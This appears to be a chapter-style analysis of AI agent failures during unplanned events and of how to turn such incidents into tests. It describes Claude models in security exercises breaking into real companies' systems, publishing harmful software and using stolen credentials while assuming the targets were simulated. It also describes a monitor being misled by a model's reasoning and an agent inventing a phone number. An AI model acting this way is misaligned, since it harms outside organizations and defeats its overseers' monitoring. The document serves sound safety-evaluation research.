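In every test described so far, somebody chose the change or wrote the software that chose it. Unplanned events, such as the power cut that hit San Francisco in December 2025, are not limited to what a test's author was able to produce, and they are the events counted in a Good–Turing estimate. They are messy evidence, however, because they have no control group and the people who know most about an incident may have reasons to tell only part of it.

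### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September.

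All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret by breaking into a computer that evaluators have set up as a target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models, Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises all relied on the false assumption that everything within reach belonged to the exercise.

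| Model | What led it outside | What it concluded about the outside systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required a public software registry | They were simulated | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | They belonged to a replica of the internet | Broke into one system, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
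| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the secret, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | The company was real and part of the exercise | Copied and altered user data |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its own target unreachable | They were part of the exercise | Tried eight times to quit, and also entered an outside system |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run separately to fresh copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the run, the model clearly labeled the output as real in about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address whether it was real in 27%. At one point it reasoned that publishing its software on the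 real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, and then decided that the registry was simulated.

The contrast between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly and they had not read the instruction that ruled out internet access. A sensible agent would start by believing that instruction, but the belief should have weakened as contrary signs accumulated. If an agent gives a 1% chance that its instructions are wrong, five independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet raise that chance to 71%, by the same arithmetic as the loaded die in Monopoly. The agent could object that the signs are not independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them. The internal research model reached roughly that conclusion after long deliberation.

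No observation can rule out a perfect replica, but even a small chance that the target was real gave a careful agent reason to stop, because a mistake would harm outsiders who had agreed to nothing. When Anthropic paused a replay of the run and asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, the model said 5% in one answer. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% at most.

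Anthropic also edited the evidence the models saw and restarted them from points in the original records. When the signs of a real target were stronger, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using the real registry, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated one.

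Opus 4.7's mistaken assumption was that it had permission. During replays, 89% of its answers to questions about the situation described the company as real, and 75% described its entry into the company's system as authorized. Proof that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. So better detection of the change would not have been enough to make the agent safe in these two incidents.

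Instructions also quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Giving the model a working way to end the task helped more. In one set of replays, Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had looked for a way to end the task in the real run, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the command. The replay results agree with the finding in ImpossibleBench that OpenAI's models cheated much less once they could hand a flawed task to a human.

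Anthropic learned of the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The first two affected organizations it contacted had noticed nothing. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run, since it flagged about 1% of the actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

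### From a missing web page to campus security

Jha and colleagues describe an incident that began with a much smaller fault. In a trial run for their study of everyday errors, they asked an agent based on GPT-5.2 to open a text file on a researcher's website and simulated a "page not found" error.

The agent recognized the error and kept looking. It wrote a program to guess similar addresses, then tried search engines and an archive of old web pages. At least one search engine temporarily blocked it. It found the researcher's public collection of code, then downloaded and read every text file in it. One file held a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems apparently treated this text as a dangerous request. The account was blocked, its billing contact received a report, and the matter eventually reached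 the university's administration and campus security.

The researchers had planned only the missing page. They had assumed that a harmless error would have harmless consequences, and OpenAI's safeguard seems to have depended on the assumption that dangerous text in an account reflects what its owner wants. Each step is easy to understand by itself, but the outcome depended on what one stranger happened to keep in a public folder, which no list of agent behaviors would include.

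### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had a reasonable plan for dark lights. Its cars detect them and treat them as four-way stops, and in uncertain cases a car waits while it asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

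The plan assumed that an assistant would answer promptly. Waymo had adopted the confirmation rule early in its deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. But delays can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. If assistants can answer 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long when 9 requests arrive each minute. When 12 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 2 cars a minute, and after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting, each for about 11 minutes.

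The real surge began at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The city's account focuses on the effects. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, mostly on hold, so the process for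 dealing with stuck cars was overloaded too.

A single car that stops and asks for help meets most of the definition of safe failure, but when many cars did so at once, they blocked the streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the cars were blocking one another, and that assistants may struggle to untangle them if the system treats each car as independent. Testing one agent at a time cannot expose this problem.

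### Cruise's collision and the maneuver that followed

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then began its routine for pulling out of the traffic lane and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024). Getting out of the way is sensible after a car brushes against another vehicle, but the routine relied on nobody being under the car. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). Without these errors, it would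 have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

Regulators learned the facts slowly. According to the report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the accident (Cruise, 2024, filed with the state). Cruise's representatives did not mention it in that day's first meetings with regulators. They played or tried to play a video that showed it, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permit. In its summary of the investigation, Cruise stresses that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive.

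The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the Waymo car in front of the ambulance should have moved. Neither stopping nor clearing the road is safe in every situation, just as trying to surface does not help a vehicle under an ice shelf. A car that misdiagnoses its situation may therefore carry out the wrong safety routine without error.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

To calculate how often agents fail after an unplanned change, researchers need to know how often agents encounter such changes. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered outside systems, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate series of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9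 of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on. Neither figure measures how likely a model is to leave a real system alone when it encounters one unexpectedly, because nobody has counted the runs in which a model encountered one.

People also seldom write a report when an agent notices something odd and copes with it. Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings is an exception, but combining it with the 1,593 stops would not give a failure rate for dark signals, because some of those stops were unrelated to dark signals.

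Not all failures become public either. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a hearing on January 9 at which Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company released the number three weeks later. It knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, but the city had documented at least four involving driverless cars. The city believes its own records are far from complete, because its staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork. Since some successes and some failures go unreported, it isn't clear whether the published cases make agents look better or worse than they are.

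Whether anyone could have foreseen an event is hard to judge afterwards. Waymo called the outage "a novel challenge". The city replied that everyone knows widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen, and it recalled an emergency in June 2025 when dispatchers had already struggled to get an effective response from Waymo's hotline. Both descriptions can be true, because Waymo had given its cars a rule for dark traffic lights but had not prepared adequately for so many at once. Whether an event counts as foreseen depends on how finely one describes it, which also makes it difficult to sort incidents into types for a Good–Turing estimate. Documents written before the event are better evidence than later opinions. For example, a risk assessment from 2024 that mentioned overloaded assistants would show that someone had foreseen that problem.

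A single event can also give a false impression of an agent's habits. In its July report, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three it discussed, had stopped by itself when it recognized a real company. For the September analysis, Anthropic replayed the run from that moment many times, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but it might never stop if the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, and it has withdrawn its earlier claim that the incidents were mainly operational failures.

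### Long trials in real settings

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by following an agent from the start and keeping the complete record. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues survey such trials and add one of their own in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. In their paper, unlike in the SAIL-ON program, "open-world" refers to long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, that people judge by reading the agent's records. These tasks need not involve a sudden change.

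In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant signing the software, publishing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had responded. The agent made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. It forgot where the correct login details were, and it invented a telephone number for the review form.

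The invented number is relevant to safe failure because the agent didn't have a number that a form required and made one up instead of asking. Other trials in the survey exposed weaknesses that develop over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, was stuck at one point in a Pokémon game for nearly 80 hours.

These trials are poorly suited to measuring recovery from a change. The evaluators want to learn the most an agent can do, so they let people help it past obstacles, which may be the events an open-world researcher wants to study. Each trial is also a sample of one that nobody can repeat exactly. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the agent's records and state in advance how much help they will give. With enough records, other researchers could find unexpected events and count both good and bad responses to them.

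### Faults injected into running systems

Chaos engineering falls between laboratory testing and waiting for an accident. Software engineers deliberately cause faults in a system that is serving real users. Netflix popularized the practice in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. To run an experiment, engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that start each second, and predict that it will hold steady. They then cause a fault in a small part of the system, compare that part with an untouched one, and end the experiment if users begin to suffer.

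An organization could deliberately introduce faults into its agents' real work. If it made a tool fail in 1 of every 1,000 jobs, then after 200,000 jobs it would have 200 responses to the fault, good and bad, and a large group of ordinary jobs for comparison. This would provide a count of how often the fault occurred and repeated responses to it, both of which incident reports lack. Because the jobs are real, the agents would also have fewer cues that they are being tested.

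Someone still has to choose the fault, so the objection about planned changes applies here too. The consequences are less controlled, because they also depend on what else is happening in the system at the time. Jha and colleagues' mishap was close to this kind of experiment, because the error was planned and the agent could reach the open internet. Their software can delay or drop network requests and return error messages with any chosen probability. After the mishap, they copied the web pages for their tasks onto the test computer so that persistent agents would not burden the real sites, but agents could still reach most of the internet.

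The method is acceptable only where people can contain the harm. For example, nobody should delay an ambulance to find out how driverless cars respond. San Francisco has proposed a safer approach, in which companies and emergency services first work through a disaster on paper, then hold exercises on the road if a city asks for them. In such an exercise, a few dozen cars on streets closed to other traffic could send confirmation requests to assistants who deliberately answer late.

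### From an incident to a repeatable test

Investigators who have a full record of an incident can turn it into a test, most quickly by restarting the record just before a harmful decision and letting a different model continue. Anthropic did this with its newer models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the software, Claude Opus 5 held back in all the replays, while Mythos 5 held back in about 23%. But on the internal research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back. Such replays also make a model continue from earlier decisions that it might not have made.

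The alternative is to rebuild the situation and let each model start from the beginning. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

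The rebuilt test also loses the central feature of the incident, which was the model's mistaken belief that its surroundings were fake. In every harmful run of the test, the model concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and it was right. A model that behaves recklessly because it has correctly recognized a simulation may behave well at work, or it may mistake real work for a simulation and behave recklessly there too. The test cannot show which. This problem is smaller for incidents that did not depend on what the agent believed about its surroundings. For example, a simulated power cut with slow assistants would reproduce most of what went wrong for Waymo.

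An unplanned event also stops being a surprise once developers respond to it. Anthropic has added these scenarios to its standard pre-release tests and has published the record of the Mythos 5 run, which later models may encounter in training. Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges in confirmation requests and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power. After these sensible repairs, a repeat of the same event will mostly test whether the repair works.

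Developers can also use such scenarios for training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on early examples of tasks with a legitimate obstacle and was rewarded in them only for accepting failure. The company released the other version, which its employees found more usable, and now considers removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy from midway through training and gave it a wider range of safety exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Testing whether an agent can learn to stop without losing its persistence would require a similar comparison, but Anthropic measured only reasoning, not how well each model recovered from solvable problems.

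An evaluator can preserve some of an incident's value by keeping its structure and changing the details. The Mythos 5 incident combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic tested part of this structure with ordinary programming tasks that an agent could not finish without crossing the boundary of its test computer. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. In the San Francisco outage, driverless cars relied on a shared source of help that failed when every car needed it. A new test could leave the traffic lights on and cut the mobile network instead, so that the cars could not reach an assistant at all.
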